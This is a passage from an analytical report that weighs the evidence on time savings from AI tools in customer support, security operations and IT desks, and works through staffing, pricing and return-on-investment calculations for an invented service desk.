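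Comparing the lowest-ranked workers who had the tool with equally low-ranked workers who lacked it should remove that error. But the average rating of those with the tool rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, which is almost exactly the estimated effect. The estimate can be right only if similar workers without the tool barely improved. It seems more likely that the calculation did not fully subtract their improvement, though this is an inference from the published averages.

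Some independent evidence supports the losses among top workers. Their customers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to come back within three days. When these workers used the tool, they also spent longer in other chats before returning to the one they had left, and took about 9 percent longer to reply.

### Two other contact centres

Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, studied another tool that suggests replies. The company gave workers access on many different dates, and the researchers checked whether the dates were related to workers' characteristics. According to *Generative AI in Action*, they found faster responses and happier customers, with effects that depended on what the customer wanted and whether a chatbot had already dealt with them. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* adds that the tool did badly when a customer had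 already experienced a service failure. This matters for companies that put a chatbot in front of their support workers, who then meet more customers whom the chatbot has just failed.

AI can also save time when only the trainers of support workers use it. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied about 150 call-centre workers at a European financial company. Trainers had previously picked three calls per worker to review before each coaching session. In May and July 2023, the trainers of two of the five teams began to receive automatic analysis of every call, from software that sorted calls into fixed categories and generated no text. Calls became about 60 seconds shorter, or 9 to 10 percent. Newer workers improved by 17 percent and longer-serving workers by 7 percent.

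That is about the same cut in handling time as at the software company, and it came from better coaching alone. A company that introduces reply suggestions and reorganises its training in the same month can't tell which one reduced handling time. Because only two teams in the study got the analysis, a change in one trainer's methods could be mistaken for an effect of the software. Fouarge and colleagues also found no rise in the average number of calls each worker took per day, because the workers only answer incoming calls.

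### When an AI agent takes the whole chat

Alibaba's later trial, in August 2024, is more relevant to the tools companies are buying now. An AI agent held the conversation while a support worker supervised and could take over. Of the 647 workers in the trial, 302 got the AI agent. The agent handled only standard problems, which made up about 6 percent of chats.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports that average chat time fell by about 3 percent across all chats and about 15 percent for the standard problems. Customers rated the standard chats 0.41 points lower out of five. Repeat contacts within seven days did not change significantly in the main analysis, which used daily data, but rose significantly when the researchers analysed the data by the hour.

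The averages combine four quite different outcomes. The table compares each with similar chats that people handled from start to finish. The paper reports its log-scale coefficients directly as percentages, so its "64.6 percent" for the quickest chats should be about 48 percent. The figures below are converted.

| What happened in the chat | Share of AI agent's chats | Chat time | Customer rating | Repeat contacts |
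|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |
| Software called in the worker for a technical problem | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points lower, weak evidence |
| Software called in the worker for an upset customer | 9% | 50% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |

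A person took over about two thirds of the AI agent's chats, and all three kinds of takeover lasted longer than chats that a person had handled from the beginning. Takeovers went worst when customers were upset. The software did not notice they were upset until late in the conversation, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages and looked for solutions less actively than in other takeovers. The researchers attribute this to workers giving up on the customer. The weakness of this matching is that these customers may also have been harder to please from the start.

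Chat time is a poor measure of staff time here. In the 35 percent of chats that the AI agent finished alone, the worker may have only glanced at a screen, so the saving in staff time could be far more than 48 percent. But those chats were only about 2 percent of the total workload (35 percent of 6 percent). Alibaba also paid workers for each standard chat regardless of who resolved it, so the trial did not reduce the company's pay per chat.

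The lower ratings are puzzling because customers whose chats the AI agent finished alone came back no more often than others. The researchers suspect that the agent's conversational style was the cause. If so, a company could fix it. Still, neither ratings nor repeat contacts alone would have been enough to judge the tool.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) covers sales rather than support, but its design would suit a support desk. It compares an AI agent with the 59 people who normally staff the live chat on 20 websites of hotels, furniture shops and similar businesses. The agent's greeting discloses that it is an AI, since that is the version a site would actually run. The researchers decided in advance that the agent would pass only if the 95 percent confidence interval excluded a shortfall of more than 10 percent in the rate at which visitors who chat go on to buy. A support desk could set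 a similar limit on repeat contacts before its trial starts, so that the results can't influence the choice.

### Security operations

The evidence in security comes largely from Microsoft, which sells the tool being tested, Security Copilot. The tool summarises incidents, explains malicious scripts, writes log searches and suggests responses. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) summarises a randomised laboratory trial by Microsoft researchers, which found that the tool cut time on set tasks by 23 percent. A laboratory trial can show what the tool does on suitable tasks, but not how often such tasks come up or whether analysts remember to use the tool on a night shift.

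Bono and colleagues studied live incidents at 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot and 88 similar ones that had not, matched by industry, country, customer size and number of Microsoft licences. They compared how the time to resolve an incident changed in each group between March and August 2024, across 95,522 incidents. Three months after adoption, resolution time in the adopting group was 30.13 percent lower than the other group's trend would predict. From a starting point of 58 minutes, that is a reduction of about 17 minutes of elapsed time per incident.

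The two decimal places suggest far more precision than the data allow. Bono and colleagues' standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from less than 1 percent to about 51 percent. The result also appeared only in the third month. Resolution took 3 percent longer in the first month and 13 percent less time in the second, and neither change was distinguishable from chance. Organisations may have needed time to learn the tool. But when three months are tested, the probability that at least one looks significant by luck is about 14 percent, and the third month only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.0487).

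The choice of organisations also biases the results in the tool's favour. The main analysis includes only adopters that ran it at least 200 times, which leaves out those that tried it and lost interest. Lowering the minimum to 100 made little difference, but organisations that used the tool 100 times had still shown some commitment to it.

Bono and colleagues acknowledge the largest problem, which is that organisations chose whether to buy Security Copilot. A security team that has just received a bigger budget might buy it, hire two analysts and pay for training in the same quarter. They also note that the organisations most likely to benefit are the most likely to pay, so even a true effect among buyers would overstate what others could expect. They call the result an association and say that it does not identify a cause. Yet they conclude it is "clear that those that adopted Copilot observed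 a productivity gain", which is more than one barely significant month can support. Quoting "30 percent faster" without the caveats overstates the evidence even more.

### Four more measures

A few months later, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, applied similar methods to four other measures: the number of alerts in each security incident, the chance that a closed incident reopens, the time to classify a data-loss alert (for example, when someone tries to copy a confidential file to a USB stick) and the time to resolve conflicts between device policies. The researchers also repeated each analysis with different assumptions about which data to include and how to model them.

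| Measure | Main result | Range in the repeated analyses | Significant at 5 percent when repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per incident | 23% fewer | 13–30% fewer | No, in none of four |
| Chance of reopening | 68% lower | 19–74% lower | No, in none of four |
| Time to classify a data-loss alert | 18% shorter | 20–30% shorter | In one of three |
| Time to resolve a device-policy conflict | 54% shorter | 38–56% shorter | Yes, in all |

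The figure for reopened incidents is the least robust. The researchers excluded organisations where more than 80 percent of incidents reopened, reasonably assuming that something unusual was happening there. Including them lowers the figure from 68 percent to 19 percent. The result for data-loss alerts applies only to real problems that a person classified by hand. The researchers found no saving for false alarms, which waste most of an analyst's day in many teams.

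The number of alerts per incident is also an indirect measure of productivity. Bono and colleagues reason that when an incident has fewer alerts, analysts stopped it earlier. The number could equally fall because somebody tuned the alert rules, which an organisation might do if it is modernising its security at the same time as buying an AI tool.

### IT administration and on-call engineering

The result on device policies is the best supported of the four and the closest to the work of an IT service desk. Policies conflict when, for example, one requires an eight-character password on a laptop and another requires twelve. Security Copilot lists the devices and settings in conflict, so an administrator doesn't have to check them one at a time. Bono and colleagues studied 207,804 conflicts at 494 organisations and compared each organisation with its own earlier record. Their study of incident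 times had too little data to make that comparison properly.

The 54 percent cut is in elapsed time, from when the software detected a conflict until somebody resolved it, capped at two days. A cut of that size is plausible for a tool that removes a tedious search, but the study does not show how many staff hours the organisations saved.

Microsoft also ran a randomised laboratory trial with IT administrators, who finished tasks 31 percent faster and were 35 percent more accurate. Neither result covers most of a service desk's work, which is forgotten passwords, access requests and broken laptops. The evidence for on-call engineers is weaker still. Meta compared incidents with and without Diviner, but engineers chose whether to use it, and METR's randomised trials measured programming rather than incident response. Applying the 15 percent figure from customer support to password resets is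 a guess, and probably a high one, since support workers already handle such requests quickly.

### Do stronger designs give smaller effects?

The table puts the main results side by side as changes in time. Some are changes in elapsed time, not staff time.

| Study | How the tool was allocated | What became shorter | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative AI in Action* | At random, by worker | Support chats | 1% |
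| *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* | At random, by worker | Support chats | 3% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | By managers, as training places came up | Support chats | 8.5% |
| Fouarge and colleagues | By the company, team by team | Support calls | 9–10% |
| Microsoft's security laboratory trial | At random, on set tasks | Security tasks | 23% |
| Bono and colleagues, incidents | By each organisation's choice to buy | Time to resolve | 30% |
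| Bono and colleagues, device policies | By each organisation's choice to buy | Time to resolve | 54% |

In live operations, the randomised trials found the smallest effects and the studies of self-selected buyers the largest. Weak designs often inflate savings. The software company's own data show this best, because the tool and the workers stay the same while the estimate falls from 47 percent to 15 as the comparison improves. Across studies, though, the type of work varies along with the design, so the differences in savings may not come from design alone. Alibaba's workers had eight-minute chats and a script, while security analysts have an hour of scattered evidence to read. A good summary should save more of the analyst's time under any study design.

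The laboratory trials were randomised and still found large effects, which fits this explanation. Researchers choose tasks that suit the tool, and everyone in the tool group has it in front of them. In a live queue, much of the work doesn't suit the tool, and Alibaba's workers didn't use it in four out of five chats.

Bono and colleagues argue that their 30 percent figure is credible partly because other studies of AI tools give "surprisingly consistent" estimates, from 23 to 56 percent. These estimates are less comparable than they look. The list includes a 34 percent cut in task time for novices in customer support, taken from an early version of the work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. But that study measured issues resolved per hour, and a 34 percent rise in that rate is only a 25 percent fall in time per issue. The equivalent for all workers, not just novices, is about 13 percent, which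 would no longer look consistent with 30 percent.

### Differences by skill

The customer support studies agree that beginners gain more than experienced workers. This finding is more reliable when workers are grouped by length of service than by past performance, because a run of bad luck can place a worker in the low-performing group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues averaged three months of performance records to reduce this problem and found no sign that it drove their result.

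The pattern isn't universal. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing trial in which 3,144 customers were randomly assigned to 40 salespeople, some of whom worked with an AI chatbot. Higher-skilled salespeople reported more motivation and freedom, while lower-skilled ones reported stress and lower morale. Both results make sense if the outcome depends on what the tool leaves for the person to do. A tool that gives beginners the answer supplies knowledge they lack, but one that handles the routine part and passes on the difficult conversations leaves them with the work they are worst at.

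A pilot at the invented desk could therefore overstate or understate a drafting tool's benefit. If the manager tests the tool on six new recruits and finds a 30 percent saving, she can't expect the same from the other 21 people. If the six most experienced people volunteer instead, the manager may wrongly conclude that the tool is useless.

### Old tools and the models of late 2026

All the measured tools are old. The software company's tool dates from 2020, and even when it was working, it offered no suggestion in 30 to 40 percent of chats. Alibaba's trials and Microsoft's study of incidents used models from 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the percentages from these studies don't show what a company would save today.

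At the software company, workers who got the tool later received a more recently updated version, but gained about as much in their first month as workers who got it earlier. This comparison covers only small updates over a few months. In METR's recent pilot, people with a newer Claude model finished a technical task much faster than people with an older one, which is better evidence that large improvements in models help the people who use them.

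The finding that top workers gain nothing is the most likely to become outdated. The 2020 tool was trained on the work of the company's best support workers, so it offered them little new. A current model may draw on the product documentation better than anyone on the support desk, and could well save an expert time on a rare fault. The share of chats that an AI agent can handle alone should also have risen well above Alibaba's 6 percent, and the total saving depends more on that share than on any other number in the trial.

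Better models help less with limits outside the conversation. If the rules forbid a refund, a customer who wants one will come back no matter how well the reply is written. A worker who returns to a chat after ten minutes elsewhere still has to reread it, and an upset customer is still harder to win back late than early.

Five months of data from 2020–21 can't provide much evidence about staff turnover or later learning, so new trials will have to measure them. The registration for *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a randomised trial of AI tools among sales and support staff at a large technology firm, lists both among its outcomes.

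## Turning saved hours into money

Suppose the invented desk finds in its trial that the drafting tool cuts active time per ticket by 15 percent, from 15 minutes to 12.75. That frees 450 hours a month, or $20,250 at $45 an hour. But the desk pays people by the month, so its payroll falls only when it employs fewer of them. Each post supplies 140 hours a month and costs $6,300.

### From hours to posts

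Tickets arrive at random. If the desk had only enough people for an average hour, the queue would grow in every busy hour and hardly ever clear. A rule of thumb from queueing theory, the square-root staffing rule, gives the number of people a desk needs at one time:

people needed at once = workload + √workload

The workload is the number of hours of work that arrive per hour. The invented desk is open 176 hours a month (22 days of eight hours) and has 3,000 hours of active time a month, so its workload is 17.0. The square root of the workload is the reserve for busy spells.

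| | Before the tool | After a 15 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| Active time per month | 3,000 hours | 2,550 hours |
| Workload | 17.0 | 14.5 |
| Reserve | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| People needed at once | 21.2 | 18.3 |
| Staff hours needed per month | 3,726 | 3,220 |
| Posts, at 140 hours each | 27 (26.6) | 23 |

Four posts cost $25,200 a month, more than the $20,250 found by multiplying hours saved by hourly cost. The figures differ because the reserve shrinks slightly with the workload and the desk already had a fraction of a post it didn't need. Multiplying can therefore understate the potential saving. In practice it usually overstates the cash saved, because the desk saves money only if it leaves the posts empty, which is harder than it looks.

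Twenty-three people supply exactly 3,220 hours, which leaves no time for meetings or training. A sensible manager would keep 24, so three people have to leave. If one leaves every two months and the desk replaces none of them, it saves 24 person-months of pay in the first year, or $151,200. Multiplying hours by cost would have given an estimate of $243,000.

A small saving may not remove any posts. If the tool had cut active time by only 1.1 percent, as Alibaba's did, the saving would nominally be worth $1,485 a month, but the desk would still need 27 people, because the posts required would fall only from 26.6 to 26.4.

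The rule suits phone and chat, where someone is waiting for a reply. A desk that answers only email needs a smaller reserve because its tickets can wait an hour. The rule also applies to each hour separately. If half of a week's tickets arrive on Monday, a tool that speeds up Thursday's work doesn't reduce the number of staff needed on Monday.

Surveys suggest that most companies don't cut staff when they adopt AI. Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that 20 percent had cut staff because of AI, while 55 percent had kept staffing stable and handled more customers. CX Dive reports that, in a later Gartner analysis, about a quarter of organisations had reduced headcount and a quarter had increased it.

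### Rotas with one person per shift

An on-call rota shows most clearly how saving hours can leave the number of posts unchanged. Suppose eight engineers take turns being on call for a week, and incidents take five hours of active time in a typical week. There are 168 hours in a week, so the workload is 0.03 and the staffing rule gives 0.2 people, which rounds up to one. If an AI agent does 90 percent of the work, the rule gives 0.06 people, which still rounds up to one. The company needs someone to be reachable at all hours, whether or not anything breaks.

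The tool therefore doesn't reduce the number of posts. It can save money if the company pays engineers for each call-out, or if the tool lets two teams share one rota. Otherwise, engineers benefit by sleeping more and losing less of the next working day, but this doesn't appear in the accounts.

### What spare hours are worth

A capacity saving (hours freed with no fall in spending) is easiest to value when work is growing. Suppose tickets at the invented desk rise from 12,000 to 13,500 a month. The desk would need 30 posts without the tool and 26 with it, so the existing 27 people can handle the work and the company avoids three hires, which would have cost $18,900 a month. The company saves this money only if it would otherwise have hired three people. If it would have let the queue grow instead, the gain is a shorter queue for customers.

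The desk can also use the saved hours to fix the causes of tickets. If a one-time effort of 450 hours removes a fault that produces 1,000 five-minute tickets a month, the desk then saves 83 hours a month and recovers the time in under six months. That may well be the best use of a capacity saving.

Security teams often have more work than people. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys showing that 67 percent of organisations report shortages of security staff and that 70 percent of analysts with under five years' experience leave within three years. For a team with two vacancies it can't fill, freed hours are worth roughly what those two people would have cost. Pricing hours at $45 isn't justified if they only lengthen the gaps between tickets.

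### Licences and usage charges

Vendors now charge for these tools in several ways at once. G2's *Fin Pricing Overview* lists April 2026 prices for Fin, a customer-service AI agent made by the software company Intercom. Intercom's help-desk software costs $29 per person per month, an add-on for support workers costs $35 a month, and conversation analysis costs $99 per thousand conversations. If the add-on price is per person, the invented desk would pay $945 a month for its 27 workers.

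When Fin deals with customers itself, Intercom charges $0.99 per "outcome", but an outcome can count even if Fin hasn't solved the customer's problem. According to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, one kind of outcome is a conversation in which the customer requests no further help after the last AI answer. Another is a procedure that the company using Fin has set up to end with a handoff to a person, in which case the company pays for both the outcome and a support worker. Intercom billed for "resolutions" until 12 March 2026, when it changed to the broader term.

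The invented desk's chatbot ended 3,000 requests a month without a person but solved only 1,500 of them. If the 900 people who came back opened new conversations, all 3,000 could count as outcomes, at a cost of $2,970, or $1.98 per solved request. After subtracting time spent on repeat contacts, the chatbot saved 80 hours of staff time, only about half a post. At $45 an hour, that time is worth $3,600, which is $630 more than the chatbot's charges before any other cost.

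Gartner (2026) predicts that the cost per resolution will exceed $3 by 2030, more than many offshore support workers cost. It cites more expensive data centres, an end to vendors' price subsidies, and harder tasks that use more computing. At $3 per resolution, the same chatbot would cost $9,000 a month to save $3,600 of staff time. Four-year forecasts of AI prices are unreliable, and the price of a given amount of model output has been falling fast. However, Gartner analyst Rita Sallam, quoted in CIO Dive, argues that the cost per completed task is still rising because AI agents take more steps. Gartner also expects rules on access to a human to raise the number of contacts that staff handle by 30 percent by 2028, so some companies may have to rehire.

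Microsoft charges for Azure SRE Agent, an AI agent for incidents, in units that cost $0.10 each in the example on its *Pricing and Billing* page. Keeping one agent available uses four units an hour, or $292 in an average month. An investigation costs about $3.53 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.17 with GPT 5.3 Codex. Diagnosing and fixing a failed deployment costs about $8.65 with Opus and $3.01 with Codex.

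A team that investigates 100 incidents a year with the more expensive model would pay $3,857 a year, or $39 per incident. About nine tenths of that is the availability charge. A team with 1,000 incidents a month would pay $3.82 per incident. Small teams may not notice this difference during a trial, because Microsoft waives the availability charge for the first 30 days. The team with 100 incidents a year would pay about $29 in the trial month and $321 the month after.

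Microsoft has published no money figure for its own savings, but these prices allow a rough check. It had more than 1,300 of these agents in March 2026, and keeping them available would cost about $380,000 a month at list prices. If they saved 20,000 hours every month, the cost is $19 per hour saved. If the later total of 50,000 hours over nine months is right, the cost is about $68 per hour, although Microsoft probably had fewer agents for much of that time. Microsoft doesn't pay itself list prices, so these figures apply to a customer with similar results.

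### The rest of the bill

Vendors advertise the costs of licences and usage. In *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, Clark adds software to coordinate the models, governance controls and the pipelines that find documents for the model to read. Somebody must also be responsible for updating those documents whenever a process changes. If the page about laptop repairs is a year out of date, the tool will draft a year-old answer. In *AI ROI falls short for customer service*, Gibson (2026) reports a Gartner finding that the most successful organisations spend nearly 1.8 times as much on data and knowledge management as on the AI uses themselves.

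The table shows a monthly bill for the invented desk's drafting tool. The licence price is Intercom's, the usage price is what Microsoft charges for a "quick question" on the cheaper model, and the document upkeep is based on Gibson's ratio. The other amounts are invented.

| Cost | Assumption | Money per month | Staff hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 25 people at $35 | $875 | |
| Usage charges | 12,000 drafts at 13 cents | $1,560 | |
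| Integration and training | $54,000 spread over three years | $1,500 | |
| Errors that reach customers | 24 a month at $50 each | $1,200 | |
| Upkeep of the documents | 1.8 times licences and usage | | 97 |
| Checking of output | Blind audit of 100 closed tickets | | 25 |
| Evaluation | A tenth of tickets kept without the tool | | 45 |
| Total | | $5,135 | 167 |

The table omits the time support workers spend reading drafts because the measured 12.75 minutes per ticket already include it. Counting it again would understate the savings.

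The desk needs 3,220 hours for tickets and 167 for the tool, which is more than 24 people can cover, so it needs 25. The tool therefore removes two posts, which saves $12,600 a month. After the cash bill, the company is $7,465 a month better off, a little over a third of the initial $20,250. If nobody leaves, or the desk replaces everyone who does, the company pays for 27 licences and is $5,205 a month worse off.

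### Bills that exceed the budget

Usage charges are hard to forecast, and overruns were common in 2026. McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence* reports that 93 percent of surveyed organisations exceeded their AI budgets. IDC's *Tokenmaxxing Is Dead. The Governance Gap Isn't* (2026) reports that 61 percent of organisations surveyed in the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa exceeded their budgets for cloud AI in 2025, but that 83 percent of the overruns were under 15 percent, which makes the problem look much smaller. A 15 percent overrun on the invented desk's usage charges would be $234 a month.

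Some overruns are far larger. IDC repeats a press report that Uber had used up its full-year AI budget by mid-April. In a survey of 396 enterprises that CIO Dive describes, a quarter had delayed or cancelled AI projects because of unforeseen costs, and a third had imposed emergency spending freezes. Mavvrik, the company behind the survey, sells software for controlling such costs. All of these surveys cover AI spending in general, and a company's coding tools may account for far more of that spending than its service desk.

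An AI agent's bill is less predictable than a drafting tool's because the agent determines how many steps it takes. McKinsey puts the variation at up to 30 times for the same task. An investigation that normally costs $3.53 could occasionally cost over $100, about as much as an hour of a senior engineer's time. Pricing by outcome avoids this, but Intercom's O'Reilly concedes in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that customers lose predictability because they don't know how many conversations they will have or how many the AI agent will resolve.

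Intercom lets customers set a hard limit on outcomes, and Microsoft offers a monthly limit on usage. But an Azure SRE Agent that reaches its limit stops working until the next month unless somebody raises the limit. The agent will reach its limit in a month with many incidents, when the team most needs it.

### Return on investment

Return on investment (ROI) expresses the net gain as a percentage of the cost:

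ROI = (return − cost) ÷ cost

The formula for converting saved hours into money is simple, but people disagree about what to include in it. Their choices produce four very different values for the same drafting tool at the same desk.

| What counts as the return | What counts as the cost | ROI |
|---|---|---|
| 450 hours at $45 | 27 licences | 2,043% |
| Two empty posts, minus running costs | Integration and training only | 498% |
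| Two empty posts | The whole cash bill | 145% |
| No empty posts | The whole cash bill | −100% |

A vendor's brochure is likely to use the method in the top row. The method in the second row, which Casoria and colleagues use, is respectable, but anyone who reads 498 percent as the return on everything the company spent will be badly misled.

Surveys of returns have the same problem. Gibson reports that 4 percent of 275 service leaders surveyed in July and August 2026 had achieved the ROI they expected from AI. CX Dive reports Gartner's analysis of 432 uses of AI in customer service, in which about a quarter had a positive return, a quarter had a negative one and 11 percent broke even. Leaders didn't know the return for the remaining 42 percent. The two results are compatible, because a project can make money and still make less than expected.

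Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 IT infrastructure and operations leaders and found that 28 percent of AI uses fully succeeded and met ROI expectations, while 20 percent failed outright. TechInformed points out that Gartner, in another survey, didn't define how large a return had to be to count as positive. Respondents also have a stake in the results. According to CX Dive, 56 percent of service leaders expected their own incentives to depend on AI outcomes in 2026. An incentive to report success makes the low success rate more believable, if anything, but such answers are a poor basis for exact percentages.

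### How accurate a tool must be

Casoria and colleagues built a model to predict, before a company buys anything, whether a tool will pay for itself. They start with a task that takes one hour by hand. The tool gives a right answer with probability E, its accuracy. A right answer still takes a share η of the hour, for writing the prompt and checking the result. When the answer is wrong, the person redoes the whole task by hand and has also lost an extra share β of the hour. On average, labour with the tool relative to labour without it is:

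Eη + (1 − E)(1 + β)

Casoria and colleagues set η to 0.75, a 25 percent cut in time, based on studies of security work. They have no data for β and also set it to 0.75, assuming that the person discovers the error only after finishing the assisted task. With an accuracy of 0.92, the sum is 0.69 + 0.14 = 0.83, so the tool saves 17 percent of labour. At an accuracy of 0.75 it saves nothing, and at 0.58 labour costs 17 percent more than before, even though the tool is right more often than not. The break-even accuracy is β ÷ (1 + β − η).

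The rework penalty matters most for less accurate tools. If a support worker can see at a glance that a draft is useless, so that β is only 0.1, a tool with an accuracy of 0.58 saves 10 percent of labour instead of adding 17 percent. At an accuracy of 0.92, the saving rises only from 17 percent to 22 percent.

The researchers applied the model to a large security operations centre (SOC) with 1,000 alerts a day, of which 208 reach an analyst. Their inputs imply about 69 hours of analysts' work a day, costing about $4,800. They compared six configurations, three using a commercial model billed by usage and three running an open model on rented chips. The table shows the result for each, calculated from the average inputs, as a percentage of labour cost without the tool.

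| Configuration | Accuracy | Labour saved | Cost of the technology | Net operating saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, high accuracy | 0.92 | 17% | 2% | 15% |
| Commercial, medium | 0.87 | 12% | 0.1% | 12% |
| Commercial, low | 0.58 | −17% | 2% | −19% |
| Rented chips, high accuracy | 0.88 | 13% | 20% | −7% |
| Rented chips, medium | 0.75 | 0% | 4% | −4% |
| Rented chips, low | 0.45 | −30% | 4% | −34% |

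Four of the six lose money before the company has spent anything on integration or training. For the other two, the net saving sets a ceiling on that spending:

highest up-front spending = net operating saving ÷ (1 + target ROI)

To break even with the most accurate model, a company can spend up to 15 percent of its labour cost on setup, spread over three years. For a 50 percent return, it can spend up to 10 percent.

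Average inputs make the decision look safer than it is, so Casoria and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations per configuration, drawing accuracy, alert numbers, working times and other inputs at random. A configuration passed if it made a profit in at least 80 percent of runs. With little uncertainty in the inputs, only the accurate commercial models passed, and only when set-up spending was under 10 percent of labour cost, or about $530,000 over three years for this SOC. When the uncertainty was 25 percent or more, none passed.

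### More accuracy or more autonomy

Better models can change the result by being right more often, which raises E, or by leaving less for a person to do, which lowers η. The table shows the labour saved for different values of E and η, with β fixed at 0.75.

| Accuracy | η = 0.75 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.25 | η = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | −17% | −3% | 12% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 19% | 38% | 56% |
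| 0.92 | 17% | 40% | 63% | 86% |
| 0.98 | 23% | 48% | 72% | 97% |

If people still spend three quarters of the original time on each task, raising accuracy from 0.92 to 0.98 adds only six percentage points to the saving, and even a perfect tool would save only 25 percent. Halving the time people spend adds much more. In the simulations, full autonomy (η = 0) raised the amount that could be spent on setting up the best models without making a loss from about 10 percent of operating cost to between 80 and 90 percent. Casoria and colleagues conclude that autonomy is the main way to turn a loss into a profit, if the model is accurate enough.

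The model assumes that people catch every wrong answer and redo the work. But η includes the time spent checking, so if η is zero, nobody checks. At an accuracy of 0.92, about 17 of the 208 alerts a day would get a wrong answer.

Casoria and colleagues deal with this through a limit on undetected errors:

most undetected errors per day = (daily operating saving − daily share of set-up cost) ÷ cost of one error

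They assume that an error exploited by an attacker costs $10.22 million, the average cost of a data breach in the United States. A fully autonomous system based on the best model, with set-up spending at 10 percent, saves about $3,840 a day, enough to cover one such breach about every seven years. The system would give some 44,000 wrong answers in that time, so the savings would cover the losses only if no more than one in 44,000 led to an average breach. A SOC cannot verify a rate that low in a trial.

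The limit is even tighter for a tool that only assists. By the same formula, with η and β at 0.75, it saves about $226 a day after set-up costs, so one breach would cancel 124 years of savings. Breaches caused by the tool should be much rarer in this case because people check its answers, but there is also far less money saved to pay for one. In both cases, only extra breaches should be counted, because analysts working alone miss attacks too.

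### How far to trust the model's inputs

The accuracy figures are the weakest part. Casoria and colleagues averaged each model's scores on six security tests, mostly multiple-choice, that each covered a largely different group of models. OpenAI's o3 scores 41 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 36 because both appear only in one hard test. GPT-4o-mini scores 87 percent and the larger GPT-4o 79, probably because GPT-4o also took harder tests. The finding that price and accuracy are unrelated therefore means little. The researchers call the tests imperfect proxies and say that many of the models are obsolete. None of the 71 models is from the current generation, and answering multiple-choice questions is a different task from investigating an alert.

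The 25 percent time saving comes from studies that timed whole tasks, including those where the tool was wrong. The calculation then subtracts the losses from wrong answers again, which makes the tool look worse. If 25 percent is the overall saving, the most accurate commercial model saves 25 percent of labour, not 17. But the 25 percent may itself be too high, because some of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks that suited the tool, and some measures elapsed time rather than labour.

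The minutes per alert (10, 30 or 60 depending on severity) are the researchers' estimates, which senior practitioners reviewed. E, η and β are the same for every task, so the minutes cancel out of the percentage of labour saved and affect only the comparison with the cost of technology and breaches. The researchers also leave out false alarms, assuming that older software filters them before an analyst sees them. Many analysts would dispute this, and a tool that dismisses false alarms correctly could save more than the researchers calculate.

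The conclusion that rented chips rarely save more than they cost depends on a generous estimate of how many a SOC needs, as the researchers acknowledge. Even with fewer chips, a typical organisation would find it harder to save money, because it gets about 100 alerts a day instead of 1,000. A SOC that size has only about $480 a day of labour to save on, and one chip at $8 an hour costs $192 a day.

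The model also converts every saved hour into money, with no allowance for shifts. Suppose this SOC works around the clock and follows the square-root rule. Its 69 hours of work a day would keep 2.9 people busy at all times, so the rule calls for 4.6 people on duty, or five in practice. A 17 percent cut in labour lowers the requirement to 3.9, so four people are enough, but a 12 percent cut lowers it only to 4.1, which still means five. The model values the 12 percent cut at about $570 a day, although the payroll stays the same.

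## Why pilot results change in routine use

The calculations so far treat the saving per ticket as fixed. That saving often changes once a tool leaves its pilot, and some of the change can be worked out in advance.

### From 450 hours to 149

Suppose the invented desk's 15 percent comes from a small pilot instead of a randomised trial of the whole queue. For a month, six volunteers use the drafting tool on the kinds of ticket that seem to suit it, and those tickets take 15 percent less active time. Applied to all 3,000 hours of active time, that is 450 hours a month. In routine use, though, only 60 percent of the desk's tickets are eligible, meaning that the tool can draft a sensible reply to them, and support workers use it on 70 percent of those:

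15% × 60% × 70% = 6.3%

| Step | Hours saved per month |
|---|---|
| Pilot saving applied to every ticket | 450 |
| Only 60 percent of tickets are eligible | 270 |
| Support workers use the tool on 70 percent of those | 189 |
| Upkeep of the tool and its documents takes 40 hours | 149 |

The desk keeps a third of the saving measured in the pilot, although the tool works as well on each ticket as it did then. By the square-root staffing rule, the desk needs 26 people instead of 27, whereas the pilot results implied 23.

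The saving is lower still if the eligible tickets are quicker than average. If they take ten minutes each, rather than the desk's average of 15, they account for 1,200 hours of work instead of 1,800. The tool then saves 126 hours, or 86 after upkeep.

This calculation works for a pilot figure that covers only tickets where people used the tool. Under the desk's own trial protocol, the result already includes the ignored drafts, so multiplying it by 70 percent would adjust for them twice.

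### The people and tickets that go first

Volunteers tend to be people who expect to gain from the tool. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied AI chatbots in 11 Danish occupations, including customer support and IT support, using a survey of 25,000 workers in late 2024. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 percent of workers had tried one at work, compared with 93 percent where employers encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training. In their model, the people who benefit most start on their own, so each push to widen use brings in people who benefit less.

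If the desk's six volunteers save 15 percent and the other 21 people save 5, the average is 7.2 percent. A rollout in waves would show this, as long as the desk compares each wave after the same number of weeks. Danish users reported larger benefits where employers encouraged use, even though wider use should have lowered the average benefit. Encouragement may therefore have raised the average more than late adopters lowered it, but these benefits are self-reported.

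Managers also choose pilot tickets that suit the tool, which is sensible in a first test. The desk can gauge how much this matters by checking how long those kinds of ticket took before the tool arrived and what share of the whole queue they make up. Alibaba's AI agent, for example, was suitable for only about 6 percent of chats.

### Use that fades, or never starts

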